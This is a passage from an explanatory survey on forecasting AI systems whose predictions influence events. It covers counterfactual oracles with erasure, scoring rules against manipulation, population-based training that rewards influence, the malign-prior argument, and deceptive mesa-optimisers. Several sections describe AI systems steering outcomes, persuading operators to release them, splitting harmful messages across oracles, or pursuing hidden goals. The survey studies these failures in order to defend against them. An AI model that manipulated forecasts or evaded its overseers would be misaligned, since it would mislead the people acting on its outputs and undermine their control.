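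The forecasting machine in the story could be the predictor itself or a different one, so a predictor with no concept of itself could still find fixed points, as long as its model of the world includes an accurate predictor that people listen to. In reply to a question, the writer conceded that the predictor might not find one, since fixing one inconsistency may create another. But a fixed point would be among the most plausible stories, so a good search would tend to find one.

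The writer also considered beam search, which extends many candidate stories at once and discards the improbable ones. In the weekly bank example, it might compare "the forecast is 5 percent and there is no run" with "the forecast is 99 percent and there is a run". If both forecasts are equally likely beforehand, the second story is slightly more probable, because its ending has a probability of 99 percent rather than 95. A search for the single most probable story would therefore select the run. Sampling stories in proportion to their probability would not strongly favour either forecast.

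The follow-up suggests asking what would happen if everyone ignored the predictor's answers, and then asking about specific actions. A related remedy builds this condition into training by erasing some answers and scoring only those.

### Training that rewards influence

Some training methods do reward a forecast for its effects. A developer could have the system try different reports, observe the score that follows each one, and make the high-scoring reports more frequent, as reinforcement learning usually does. In the festival example, reports of 75 percent would earn a slightly better average score than reports of 70 percent, so training would favour them. Oesterheld and colleagues note that standard methods of this kind lead towards the best-scoring report, even with the scoring rule that leads ordinary gradient descent to a fixed point.

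Training can reward a system for influencing outcomes only if its reports affect those outcomes during training. A system that practises on questions whose answers were settled before it saw them cannot influence those answers, whatever the training method. The danger arises when developers continue such training on forecasts that people read and act on.

The reward can also enter through a second layer of training. Developers often train many versions of a system and keep the ones that perform best. Each version may learn by ordinary gradient descent, but developers choose between versions by comparing results that include the effects of their earlier outputs. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this matters on small artificial problems. In these problems, a learner can improve its score either by predicting well or by changing its future data.

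In the first problem, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step, both with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction is zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removes all randomness from the first number at the next step. This raises the expected squared error on the second number from 1 to at least 1.25, but makes the next step easier. A learner that considers only its current loss has no reason to predict more than 0.5.

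The second problem is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous action. Defecting raises its reward by half a point now but lowers it by a full point in the next round. A learner that always defects gets −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should defect. Cooperation is a warning sign because it means the learner is giving up reward now to improve its future situation.

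Learners with ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, although each one still trained on its immediate loss or reward. They failed more often when the copying was more frequent.

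One explanation is that selection rewards results over a longer period than the learner's own training does. But this doesn't explain the failures that occurred when copying followed every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its current reward tends to be higher. Selection can then favour cooperation without any calculation about the future.

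They tested this second explanation using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the average reward of each action, without any selection between learners. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner ended up cooperating most of the time. This required an artificial start, in which the learner had one stored memory of defecting and losing half a point, and the game began as if it had just cooperated. Without that start, the learner always learned to defect. The result shows that a method meant to be short-sighted can fail, but it doesn't show that this happens often.

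The third experiment simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article increased the reader's interest in its topic and changed how likely that type of reader was to return. The recommenders learned to predict clicks, and population-based training selected for accuracy among 20 of them. Across 20 trials, selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made both the audience and its interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, selection led to this extra change only when accuracy was above 60 percent. Below that, recommenders under selection changed the audience less than the others did.

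The researchers designed these environments so that influencing the data would help the learners and be easy to discover, and the learners were tiny. So the experiments don't show how often a large forecasting system would find a way to influence its data. They do show that adding a step that selects the most accurate versions, without changing how accuracy is measured, can produce a system that changes what it predicts.

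Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner makes the future easier to predict, the next learner in that copy benefits instead. This brought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma close to its level under ordinary training, although with ten learners and copying at every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20 percent of the time. In the news simulation, swapping did not significantly affect how much the audience changed. The copies had developed different audiences, so a learner that moved between them faced a different prediction problem each time.

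## Forecasts scored only when nobody reads them

A forecast can influence the event it describes only if somebody reads it first. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses this fact to design a "counterfactual oracle". An oracle here is a question-answering AI system, not a reflective oracle.

An operator asks about something measurable, such as whether a bank will suffer a run this week, and the system answers. A random device then determines what happens to the answer. Usually the system shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. Occasionally the device triggers an erasure, E, and nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic process stores it, waits for the week to end and rewards the system using a proper scoring rule. So:

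expected reward = P(E) × (expected score of the answer, given E)

The operator fixes P(E), so P(E) doesn't affect which report is best. Given E, the chance of a run doesn't depend on the report, which proper scoring rules require. The best report is therefore the probability of a run given that nobody reads the report.

Suppose the erasure rate is 1 percent, and depositors who see no forecast stay calm, which leaves a 5 percent chance of a run. After an erasure, a report of 5 percent has an expected log loss of 0.29 bits. A report of 99 percent, which had the lowest loss when the newspaper published and scored every forecast, now has an expected loss of 6.3 bits. Since only 1 percent of forecasts are scored, the expected losses per week are 0.0029 and 0.063 bits, and the 5 percent report still has the lower loss. In the other 99 percent of weeks, the newspaper prints 5 percent, depositors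 stay calm, and the forecast is also accurate.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the method as switching at random between a mode in which people read the system's answer and one in which the system is rewarded for it, so that the system never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted this to hold for a system of any intelligence, so they assume that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the system, and that release would bring the highest possible reward. With erasure, that answer earns nothing, because the system's episode ends before anyone reads it. The argument also assumes that the system can't trick the automatic scorer.

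Five years earlier, a commenter on Muehlhauser's taxonomy proposed a version of the idea. The proposed predictor would use a quantum random number generator to occasionally output "no predictions today, run me again tomorrow", and all its forecasts would be conditional on that output. The commenter had noticed that a predictor inside a decision procedure creates no feedback loop, because it forecasts what would follow from each decision and affects the world only through the decision. The 2017 design adds a reward for making such conditional forecasts accurately.

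### A short list of answers

Some answers can be judged only after people act on them, such as a recommendation about which research project to fund. For these, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that its operators consider safe. The list might contain just "yes" and "no", or every message they think is too short to be dangerous. People read every answer and reward the system based on the results. To judge a recommended project, they could fund it along with another picked at random, and base the reward on how much better the recommended one did.

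The operators must reward each answer separately, because a system rewarded over many answers could spread a harmful message across several that look harmless. Two systems could also split a harmful message between them. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They could ask one system for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check the first half before requesting the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each system could supply half of a message that persuades them to release both systems.

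A short list makes elaborate manipulation harder but doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. If the newspaper's list contains only 5 percent and 99 percent, a system that searches for the best score still picks 99 percent and causes the run. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where reading the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

### When the unread world is the wrong one

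The counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, so the forecast can be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke show this with a small neural network that forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecasts, the companies earn 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people do read them, each company earns 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of its forecast. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, a forecast of 6 raises the profit to 7.8, and the only forecast that stays correct after publication is 10.5. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone read them. Its error fell to zero on those forecasts but not on published ones.

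For warnings, the most useful forecast is often one of what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. In the earlier fire example, where no published forecast could be right, a counterfactual oracle would report that deaths are almost certain if nobody hears the forecast, and the town would evacuate.

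The answers could become less useful as people come to depend on them. One of the 2012 commenters imagined governments and businesses so reliant on forecasts that the oracle, predicting what happens without one, always predicts an economic crash. Another expected it to predict that people would wait a day and ask again. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the missing answer with one from a much simpler system. In erased weeks, for example, the newspaper could print the average from past years, and the oracle would forecast the chance of a run given that figure. Somebody still has to choose the replacement, and the oracle must have no control over the choice.

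What people do after an erasure also matters. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment works gets an informative answer only if doctors try the treatment in the erased cases. Citing research on clinical models, Boeken (2026) notes in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* that a correct forecast can do harm by leading to a bad action. Erasure doesn't prevent this. The medical model that predicted a low pneumonia risk for asthmatic patients would still do so, because doctors who saw no forecast would keep treating those patients aggressively.

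### Few scored cases

At an erasure rate of 1 percent, a weekly forecast produces one score about every two years, and 1,000 scores would take about 1,900 years. A higher rate produces scores faster but withholds more answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow many questions per erasure, so a newspaper that forecasts 200 banks separately would get 200 scores from one erased week. However, the same events might affect many of the banks.

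Developers could also train the system on old records before they start erasing answers. Rubi and Johannes explain that old records can't fully replace erasures, because the system's forecasts had no effect on those records. Any number of old records would therefore fit two rules equally well: "forecast what happens if nobody reads this" and "forecast what happens, including the effects of this forecast". Even a few erasures can help distinguish the two rules. In the company example, a system following the second rule might report 10.5, but the profit after an erasure would be 6.

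*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes erasing answers only in the system's planning model, so people could read every real answer. But without real erasures to test the forecasts, their accuracy would depend on how well the model predicted what people do when they haven't read an answer.

### Several oracles at once

Suppose two newspapers each use a counterfactual oracle with its own 1 percent erasure rate, and depositors panic if either paper prints 50 percent or more. If the second oracle reports 98 percent, erasing the first one's answer makes little difference, because depositors still see the second paper's forecast 99 percent of the time. The chance of a run given the first erasure is 0.99 × 99% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 98 percent, so the first oracle's best report is also 98 percent. Each forecast is right given the other, and together they cause the run. The oracles could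 equally well both report 5 percent, but the scoring no longer rules out the run.

Rubi and Johannes describe the same problem for two AI companies that each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. It can also occur at one company if users who lose an answer rephrase the question and ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warned against putting an erased question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate it. The operator wants the probability given that both answers go unread. In the newspaper example, using a single random draw to decide whether to erase both answers would make 5 percent the best report again, but the rival papers would have to agree to share the draw.

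One could instead ask about a world with no oracles, but people there would still want answers and might build one, and the forecast would have to account for that. A commenter suggested imagining a world where, as if by a law of nature, nobody can ever read an oracle's answer, so people would have no reason to build another. But a random draw can't produce a week like that in the real world, and Rubi and Johannes know of no way to train for a world in which oracles are impossible.

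### Does the system understand the erasure?

Another objection from 2012 was that a predictor might simulate the whole world, including its own computer, without identifying that computer as itself. An instruction about "your own output" would then never take effect. The 2017 design depends less on such an instruction. The system answers before the random draw, so it can't give one answer for erased cases and another for published ones. Any computation that predicts erased cases well will score well, whether or not it contains a concept of erasure. This protection fails if the system can predict the draw.

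Even a system asked to forecast what would happen if nobody read its answer might choose that answer partly for its effects on the real world. Rubi and Johannes compare it to a person asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The fight is imaginary, but the person may pick an answer that impresses their friends. An oracle that aims for a high score over many questions could distort one forecast so that people ask it easier questions later. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by assuming that the system pursues only the reward of the current episode.

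### Consequence-blind oracles

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores every connection between its forecast and the world when choosing the forecast. They argue that a counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one only to the extent that it is consequence-blind. M is consequence-blind by definition.

An oracle scored only on forecasts that nobody reads has no incentive to steer events. Like the predictor that revises a story until it is plausible, it can still arrive at a fixed point, which is a forecast that remains accurate after people read it and react. It would not select that forecast for its score, but the forecast could still be one that predicts a bank run and causes it.

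Nobody has proved that a training method produces this property. Rubi and Johannes see one reason for hope. If training favours simpler procedures, it may favour honesty, because honest reporting requires only an estimate of the probabilities, while steering requires further calculation as well. When a commenter asked them why oracles wouldn't consider only the current question by default, one of them replied that this was more likely than not, but that nothing in training pushes towards it and nobody can yet test for it. Full blindness is more demanding, because it also excludes cooperation with copies of the system that reason in the same way. Consequence-invariant training, in which no update depends on what happens after people use the outputs, has a similar aim.

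### Scoring forecasters against each other

A decision maker can also ask what would happen under each available action. If the forecasts affect the outcome only through the choice of action, the forecast for a given action can't change its own accuracy. But nobody can score the forecasts for actions that weren't taken, as with the waterworks manager's unused pump.

Suppose a hospital must choose between treatment A, which cures 50 percent of patients, and treatment B, which cures 25 percent. It picks the treatment with the better forecast and scores only that forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the hospital chooses A and the expected log loss is 1 bit. If the forecaster instead reports 20 percent for A, the hospital chooses B, and the expected loss falls to 0.81 bits because B's result is easier to predict.

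*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) takes this problem from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can give a single forecaster the right incentives if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. Later researchers showed that the decision maker can get honest forecasts by choosing at random, but only if every action, even a disastrous one, has some chance of being chosen. Another option is to reward the forecaster according to how good the result is, which requires putting a value on every outcome.

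Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters. Each one's score is its accuracy on the chosen action minus the average accuracy of the others. The decision maker is "optimistic", meaning it judges each action by the most favourable forecast. The table shows the results for two forecasters who both report 25 percent for B.

| Reports for A | Treatment chosen | Expected losses | Expected scores |
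|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | A | 1.00 and 1.00 bits | 0 and 0 |
| 20% and 50% | A | 1.32 and 1.00 bits | −0.32 and +0.32 |
| 20% and 20% | B | 0.81 and 0.81 bits | 0 and 0 |

Steering the hospital to B lowers both losses equally, so neither forecaster gains. If both understate A, either can gain 0.32 by telling the truth. In an equilibrium, no forecaster can do better by changing only its own report. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best action and all the forecasts for that action are correct. Forecasters have no reason to lie about the other actions, but those forecasts may be wrong. The decision maker can get honest forecasts for more actions by choosing at random among the actions it finds acceptable, without risking a disastrous one.

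The proof assumes that every forecaster has the true probabilities. Suppose the second forecaster has no information and always reports 50 percent, and the hospital averages the two forecasts. The first forecaster scores zero if the hospital chooses A and can score 0.19 if it chooses B. By reporting 20 percent for A, it lowers A's average to 35 percent, below B's 37.5 percent, so the hospital chooses B. Hudson leaves the case of forecasters with different information to future work. Another theorem in the paper shows that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can provide the proof's guarantee, so the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

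Hudson also tested the method on small neural networks that forecast eight outcomes for each of eight actions. The training deliberately rewarded networks for influencing the choice. Without competition, they became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, and the decision maker's benefit stopped rising early. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's benefit kept rising. Zero-sum scoring also reduced manipulation by networks that had already learned to manipulate. It worked fastest when the competing forecasts came from the same network but differed slightly, which suggests that the method can work despite small disagreements.

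The list of actions must also be detailed enough. In one of Hudson's examples, a professor asks for forecasts about several restaurants without specifying what to order. A forecaster can make the outcome more predictable by discouraging the professor from ordering an expensive dish. More detailed descriptions mean many more actions, but the professor can find the best of 1,024 in ten rounds by comparing two groups at a time.

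*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* studies the same requirement more generally. If some recorded variables capture all of a forecast's influence, forecasts conditional on those variables have a correct value that publication can't change. The paper proves that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail to reward the correct value even then. In the bank example, the variables would have to include how thousands of depositors react, which no single decision maker chooses.

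## Hypotheses that contain agents: the malign prior argument

Erasing answers removes a system's reward for steering events, and M never had such a reward. But each of M's forecasts is a weighted average over programs, and some of those programs may simulate agents who have their own reasons to steer events. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that such programs may hold most of the weight whenever somebody uses M for an important decision. Researchers call a prior with this property malign. *Malign Prior Arguments*, a LessWrong reading list by abramdemski last updated in February 2026, collects later variations.

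The shortest program for our data might simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates how such an indirect program could be shorter than a direct one, using a hypothetical version of the programming language Python in which people must type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost any long program would be to type one command that runs quoted text as ordinary Python, and put the rest of the program inside the quotation marks. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, nearly all short programs would bypass them.

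The argument has six steps.

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, the cells of a grid switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Known programs for these rules take between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the language.
2. If such a universe runs for long enough, agents with preferences may evolve in it and gain control of much of it.
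3. The agents discover that a short program could produce their physics. They infer that some programs in M simulate their universe and print what happens at a particular place in it, so they can influence M by controlling places that are easy to specify.
4. They look for universes in which people use M to make important decisions, and work out what data those people have given it.
5. They write out the same data at the places they control. Programs that read these places therefore predict the data correctly and keep their weight while other programs drop out.
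6. When a decision comes that matters to them, they write whatever continuation will lead people to choose as they wish.

Xu illustrates the third step with a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could change this program's output by moving iron. The program is long and has almost no weight, so anyone trying to influence M would look for shorter ones. In the sixth step, the agents might be tempted to target a decision about which computer program to run next, since they might get people to run one that recreates them. The bound on M's total error permits this, because one late deviation uses only part of it.

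### Two programs for the same recording

Suppose M receives the recording from a camera on Earth. The direct program simulates our physics from the beginning of the universe and then finds the camera. Finding it may take many bits, because the program has to specify details that the laws of physics don't: a planet, a device, a starting time and a way of turning the state of a memory chip into 0s and 1s.

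The agents' program also needs a rule for reading bits from a universe, but the agents can keep that rule short by writing their message where a simple rule would read it. For example, if a simple rule would read the highest-energy events, they can write their message in high-energy events. They still have to select our camera's recording from all the data they might imitate, but they care only about data that feed important decisions, so they can ignore nearly every other place in our universe. If they imitate 2^40 recordings equally often, selecting ours takes 40 bits, which may be far fewer than the direct program needs to find the camera.

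Xu estimates the length of a program for a universe with agents in it. The estimate is 6 bytes for the rules of the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for a rule that reads one cell at long intervals, for a total of 16 bytes (128 bits). Xu widens this to between 10 and 1,000 bytes (80 to 8,000 bits). The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate, since Xu gives no example of an 8-by-8 pattern that leads to intelligent life.

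Two further guesses concern how narrowly the agents can choose their targets. The length of their program depends on the universal machine, so they can concentrate on people who use a machine that makes it short. If people use such a machine in only one universe in a million to a billion, ignoring the others lets the agents put a million to a billion times as much weight on each remaining one, a gain of 20 to 30 bits. If only one decision in 1,000 is important, ignoring the rest gains another 10 bits.

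The table below applies these guesses to an example. It uses the middle of Xu's range for aiming and assumes a 1 percent chance that the agents try. The other numbers are invented.

| Part of the program | Direct program | Agents, output easy to read | Agents, output hard to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Rule for reading the output | 400 | 150 | 400 |
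| Agents try to influence M | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Selecting our recording | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Saving from aiming | 0 | −35 | −35 |
| Total | 1,400 | 1,202 | 1,452 |

If the agents' output is easy to read, their program is 198 bits shorter than the direct one, and M gives it nearly all the weight. If their output is as hard to read as our camera, their program is 52 bits longer and gets almost no weight. Aiming multiplies the agents' weight by a billion to a trillion, which is equivalent to shortening their program by about 30 to 40 bits. Removing that advantage would change neither result, and it is small compared with Xu's range for the universe itself, which spans 7,920 bits. The outcome depends mostly on how hard it is to point to a camera and how much the agents can simplify the rule for reading their own output.

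Xu also guesses that M would receive at least a million bytes of data before an important decision, and that the agents' program could therefore use about a million bytes for details that make its inhabitants care about that decision. This allowance seems too large, because the agents' program must be compared with the shortest direct program for the data, which may be much shorter than the data itself. For example, a short program can output a million digits of π, and a program a million bytes longer would have negligible prior weight in comparison.

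*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes a comparison by Wei Dai that doesn't require estimating the length of the laws of physics. He assumes that both universes have the same laws, so only their starting conditions and reading rules can differ. In his scenario, the agents build a trillion physical copies of our world, each with hidden machines that can intervene at crucial moments. Wei Dai argues that each copy has about as much weight in M as the original, so the copies together outweigh it.

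A reply in the comments denies that a trillion simulations have a trillion times the weight of one, and counting bits supports this. Picking one simulation out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, so each has about a trillionth of the weight that a single, easily located simulation would have, and together they have about the same weight as that one. More copies help the agents only if they make some copy easier to find.

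### Can the agents find the output?

Agents inside a program can study their universe, but they can't see the tape on which the program prints. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* argues that they therefore can't control what is printed, because for every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally simple machine prints a 0 in the same situation. In one example, a machine has 80 instructions for its output tape, each of which can write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That makes 3^80 combinations, so the agents face about 127 bits of uncertainty, which the response argues no amount of intelligence can reduce.

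Christiano replied in the comments that the direct program faces the same difficulty. Its rule for reading our camera is also one among an enormous number of possible rules, and nobody designed the camera to be easy for a program to read. The agents also don't have to guess a single rule correctly. They could encode their message in star-sized clumps of matter, in photons of unusually high energy and in a quadrillion cameras, and every program that reads any of these would add to the agents' weight.

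The symmetry between 0 and 1 doesn't protect M's users. Suppose the data so far are 0110 and the agents want M to predict a 1 next. They send 01101 as a series of photons with two frequencies. A machine that reads the two frequencies the other way round prints 10010, which contradicts the data at the first symbol, so it is ruled out before the critical forecast. The remaining machines that read the photons all print a 1 next.

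A better objection is that agents take a long time to evolve, and by then most programs that simulate their universe will already have printed a lot of output that the agents could not control. Christiano accepts that agents cannot control most outputs, but points to programs that start printing only after some event that never occurs naturally and that the agents could cause. Xu adds that the direct program also has to specify when to start, and that some very large numbers have short descriptions.

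### A harmless program with the same advantage

The critic also proposed a program that could compete with the agents. The agents have an advantage over the direct program because they consider only data used in important decisions, but a program could do this without agents. It would search possible universes for such data and print what it found, giving more weight to simpler sequences. With no agents planning to deceive anyone, nothing in the program would deliberately falsify its predictions.

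The critic estimated the length of each program as a range, and was 50 percent confident that their best guess after another hour of thought would fall within it.

| What the program has to specify | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 bits | 10–50 bits |
| Printing has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| Agents guess how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
| Agents decide to imitate important data | 15 | 8–35 |
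| Agents later deviate | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the agents' program | 96 | |
| Program that searches directly | 30 | 18–100 |

With a lead of 66 bits, the harmless program would have about 7 × 10^19 times as much weight as the agents' program. M would then predict important data well and assign very little probability to a deviation.

Christiano disputed several entries. The guesses of 15 and 5 bits together imply that only about one civilisation in a million tries to influence M and then deviates, which he called "surprisingly low but not totally indefensible". He also thought a program could search for conspicuous messages instead of important decisions. Agents who wanted such a program to find their messages could make them very easy to describe, whereas nobody arranges important decisions to be easy to describe.

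The critic agreed that this would save the agents a significant number of bits and lowered the guess for controlling the output from 40 to 25. On these estimates, the harmless program still has a 51-bit advantage. But nobody has written either program, and the original range for controlling the output alone is 132 bits wide. We can learn from the exchange which quantities matter, but not which program is shorter.

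### Agents who cannot compute M

The agents live in computable universes, and no program can compute M, so they can't use M themselves or simulate anyone who does. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist (2024) concludes that the agents must be studying people who use a computable substitute. A practical substitute would favour fast programs. The agents' own program would have little weight in it, because that program is slowed down by simulating a whole universe, most of which is irrelevant to the prediction. On this view, the agents can influence only M, and they can't work out what influence they want because they can study only the substitute.

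The agents face a further problem if they simulate a person whose predictor runs the agents' own program. Their universe then contains a copy of itself, which runs more slowly because the original also has to simulate everything else. By the time the agents see the simulated person read their output, they will have written it long ago and can no longer change it.

One commenter replied that the agents don't need exact simulations. An expert advising a government alongside nine others can guess which signals will earn its trust, and exploit them, without simulating the government and the other advisers. Similarly, a chess program can choose good moves even if it assumes that play becomes random a few moves ahead. The agents might make similarly approximate predictions about how people would use M.

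nostalgebraist doubts that approximation is harmless here. In some physical problems, a tiny effect that a simplified theory leaves out determines the main result. The air next to an aircraft's wing, for instance, forms a very thin layer that affects how the whole wing behaves. In the malign prior argument, the agents approximate people who use an approximation of M, which contains agents who make still cruder approximations, and so on. Nobody has shown whether the behaviour at successive levels settles down or what it settles on.

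Reflective oracles, which let predictors reason about each other consistently, would remove the need for approximation. But one commenter argued that agents who reacted to such an oracle could send only random noise through it. Another answered that an oracle consistent with only two of 2^100 possible actions has narrowed the choice by 99 bits. Both wanted a formal model of the situation but did not have one.

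The agents may also end up manipulating nobody. If the users of M are themselves agents in computable universes, nostalgebraist argues, each side would prefer that nobody manipulated M, and agents who reason alike could all decline to do so. Xu raises the related possibility that everyone distrusts M, so nobody uses it and nobody has a reason to influence it. This fails if some civilisation starts to use M, or a close approximation, before noticing the problem.

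### Competing agents and their motives

If many civilisations try to push a forecast in different directions, their efforts might cancel out. Xu replies that a hypothesis's weight falls so quickly with its length that a single universe may dominate. Civilisations with different values may also care about different decisions. Even 100 equally simple civilisations could share the gains if each acted with 1 percent probability.

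The agents lose little weight if they act only rarely. If they assign a 1 percent chance to the symbol that occurs, their weight falls by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits. Christiano points out that influence doesn't fall in proportion to weight. If the agents have 1,000 times the weight of the direct program, they hold 99.9 percent of the total, and halving their weight still leaves them with 99.8 percent. So the agents' losses matter only when they are close to the size of their lead over the direct program.

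Deviating late needs no extra instruction in the program, as Xu's earlier reply explained, but the agents who deviate have less weight if only some civilisations would do so. If only one civilisation in 32 would deviate, their weight is 5 bits lower than if all would.

The critic's 5 bits come from an argument about survival. Agents who know that someone is running their universe to make predictions might fear that a wrong prediction would end it. Most civilisations would then prefer to keep predicting correctly. Christiano answered that people using M in practice would reason about what such programs contain without needing to run them, so a wrong prediction would not end a simulation.

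This answer weakens Christiano's own argument, because the agents have a reason to act only if people's conclusions about them depend on what they actually do. He wrote that "the whole argument breaks down" if no civilisation reasons this way. He named the agents' motivation as his main uncertainty.

### Wyeth's partial change of mind

In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth explains that conversations at a conference partly changed his earlier view that the argument described no attack. He had reasoned that if M gives a high probability to a simulation, perhaps we should too.

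We know that any predictor in our universe is a physical object that gets its data from a device connected to it. M's definition doesn't include this knowledge, and the omission gives the agents' program an advantage over the direct program. Data from inside a star or a cloud of dust are also candidates, so the direct program needs extra bits to locate an inhabited planet and a sensor. The agents' program doesn't need most of these bits, because agents who want to influence decisions look only for decision makers.

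Wyeth still sees many obstacles. He calls the agents' universe Adversaria and ours Predictoria. Adversaria has to meet six conditions:

- A short program must describe it.
- Intelligent life must evolve there without special instructions, since a program that already contained a description of intelligence could use it to find the predictor in our universe directly.
- This must probably happen fairly early, because pointing to a very late time may take too many bits.
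- The inhabitants must care strongly about influencing universes with which they have no physical contact.
- They need a large amount of computing power.
- They may have to coordinate with other civilisations that have the same plan, although computable universes may be unable to reason about each other well.

Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, since otherwise the agents would need to run far more simulations to include it. Its predictor must also be able to reason about Adversaria. Even if all these conditions hold, Wyeth thinks Adversaria has no overwhelming advantage at the start and loses weight as time passes without an intervention. He finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he guesses that M is probably not malign in practice.

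### The same argument without M

David Matolcsi extended the argument beyond M in a 2024 post titled *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. A predictor can conclude that it may be in a simulation without weighing programs by length. If it considers this likely, its forecasts of its own future data depend on what it thinks the simulators will do. Simulators who want to influence it then have a reason to make simulations that look like its situation.

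A review of Xu's post reaches a similar conclusion through a story. Wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being soon understands the world's simple laws, but those laws don't explain why it sees through its own eyes and not a milkmaid's. It works out which civilisations are likely to exist in other universes and finds that many would simulate exactly its point of view. The hypothesis that it is in such a simulation explains its observations so well that it starts to serve the supposed simulators instead of the wizards.

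The reviewer identifies three conditions for this failure: the system prefers simple explanations, it can reason well about other possible universes, and its hypotheses directly describe its own observations. The reviewer calls the third condition cartesianism. A cartesian hypothesis about our universe needs extra rules to connect the physics to the system's sensors, and the agents gain by making their version of those rules shorter. On this view, the speed prior and neural networks are also vulnerable, so it is not very reassuring that nobody can compute M.

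Another commenter thought the being didn't reason like a person, because people find concrete facts, such as the wizard in front of them, more persuasive than a long argument about other universes. The commenter suggested that an AI system could refuse to act when different descriptions of its goal conflict. The reviewer answered that a system that stopped at every small conflict would never act, and one that tolerated small conflicts would still follow the agents, because the simulation would look overwhelmingly more likely to it than the truth.

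Several people in these discussions share the view in the title of Charlie Steiner's 2022 post, *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.* In the comments on nostalgebraist's post, one defender of the argument says it applies to designs in which a hand-written module works out where the system is and the system acts on the answer without questioning it. A system that grew out of a language model would probably examine a strange conclusion about simulators before acting on it.

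Another reply is that the argument describes an extreme form of a common problem. Suppose a program plans by searching through possible actions, guided by an estimate of how promising each situation is. If the estimate overvalues money, the program will choose plans for getting money even though money is not part of its stated goal. The error is in an assumption used during the search, so checking the goal won't reveal it.

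### Goal-directed programs found by a search

The agents in Christiano's argument have to evolve in a simulated universe, but a search for good predictors might find a goal-directed program without simulating a universe. Some researchers call such a program a daemon or a mesa-optimiser. It has its own goal and performs well in training, perhaps only because doing so serves that goal.

The defender in the debate about time-limited induction under Wyeth's post came to doubt that the search would settle on another general prediction method, because running a program through another predictor is almost never the shortest way to run it. The critic answered that the description of a moderately complicated world can be much longer than those of many prediction methods.

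A general prediction method can keep much of the weight without being the shortest description of the world. Suppose the shortest program for the world has 9,500 bits and the method has 500. The method starts with 2^9,000 times as much weight and loses some of this lead as it learns. If its regret bound for this world is 9,000 bits, its weight never falls below that of the program that describes the world directly, so it can keep at least half of their combined weight forever. This doesn't make the method harmful, but if it has goals of its own, it can make false forecasts until it has used up whatever remains of its lead.

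The method must also run within the search's time limit, so it has to predict more efficiently than the search that contains it. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post concluded that an induction algorithm that used computing power as efficiently as possible would have no daemons, because no program inside it could predict better. The algorithms people build are rarely that efficient.

Favouring fast programs doesn't guarantee safety, because a fast program could still contain a neural network that spends time on its own goals. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* summarises this argument from Evan Hubinger's 2019 post, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* A fast program may solve a problem by searching for a network and then running it. Suppose it takes 1,000 steps to find a network that runs in 50 steps, and 5,000 steps to find one that runs in 10. Finding and running the first network is faster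 overall, at 1,050 steps against 5,010, but that network takes 40 steps more than necessary. A network with goals could use those steps to pursue them. The argument doesn't show that fast programs usually contain such networks.

### Proposed repairs

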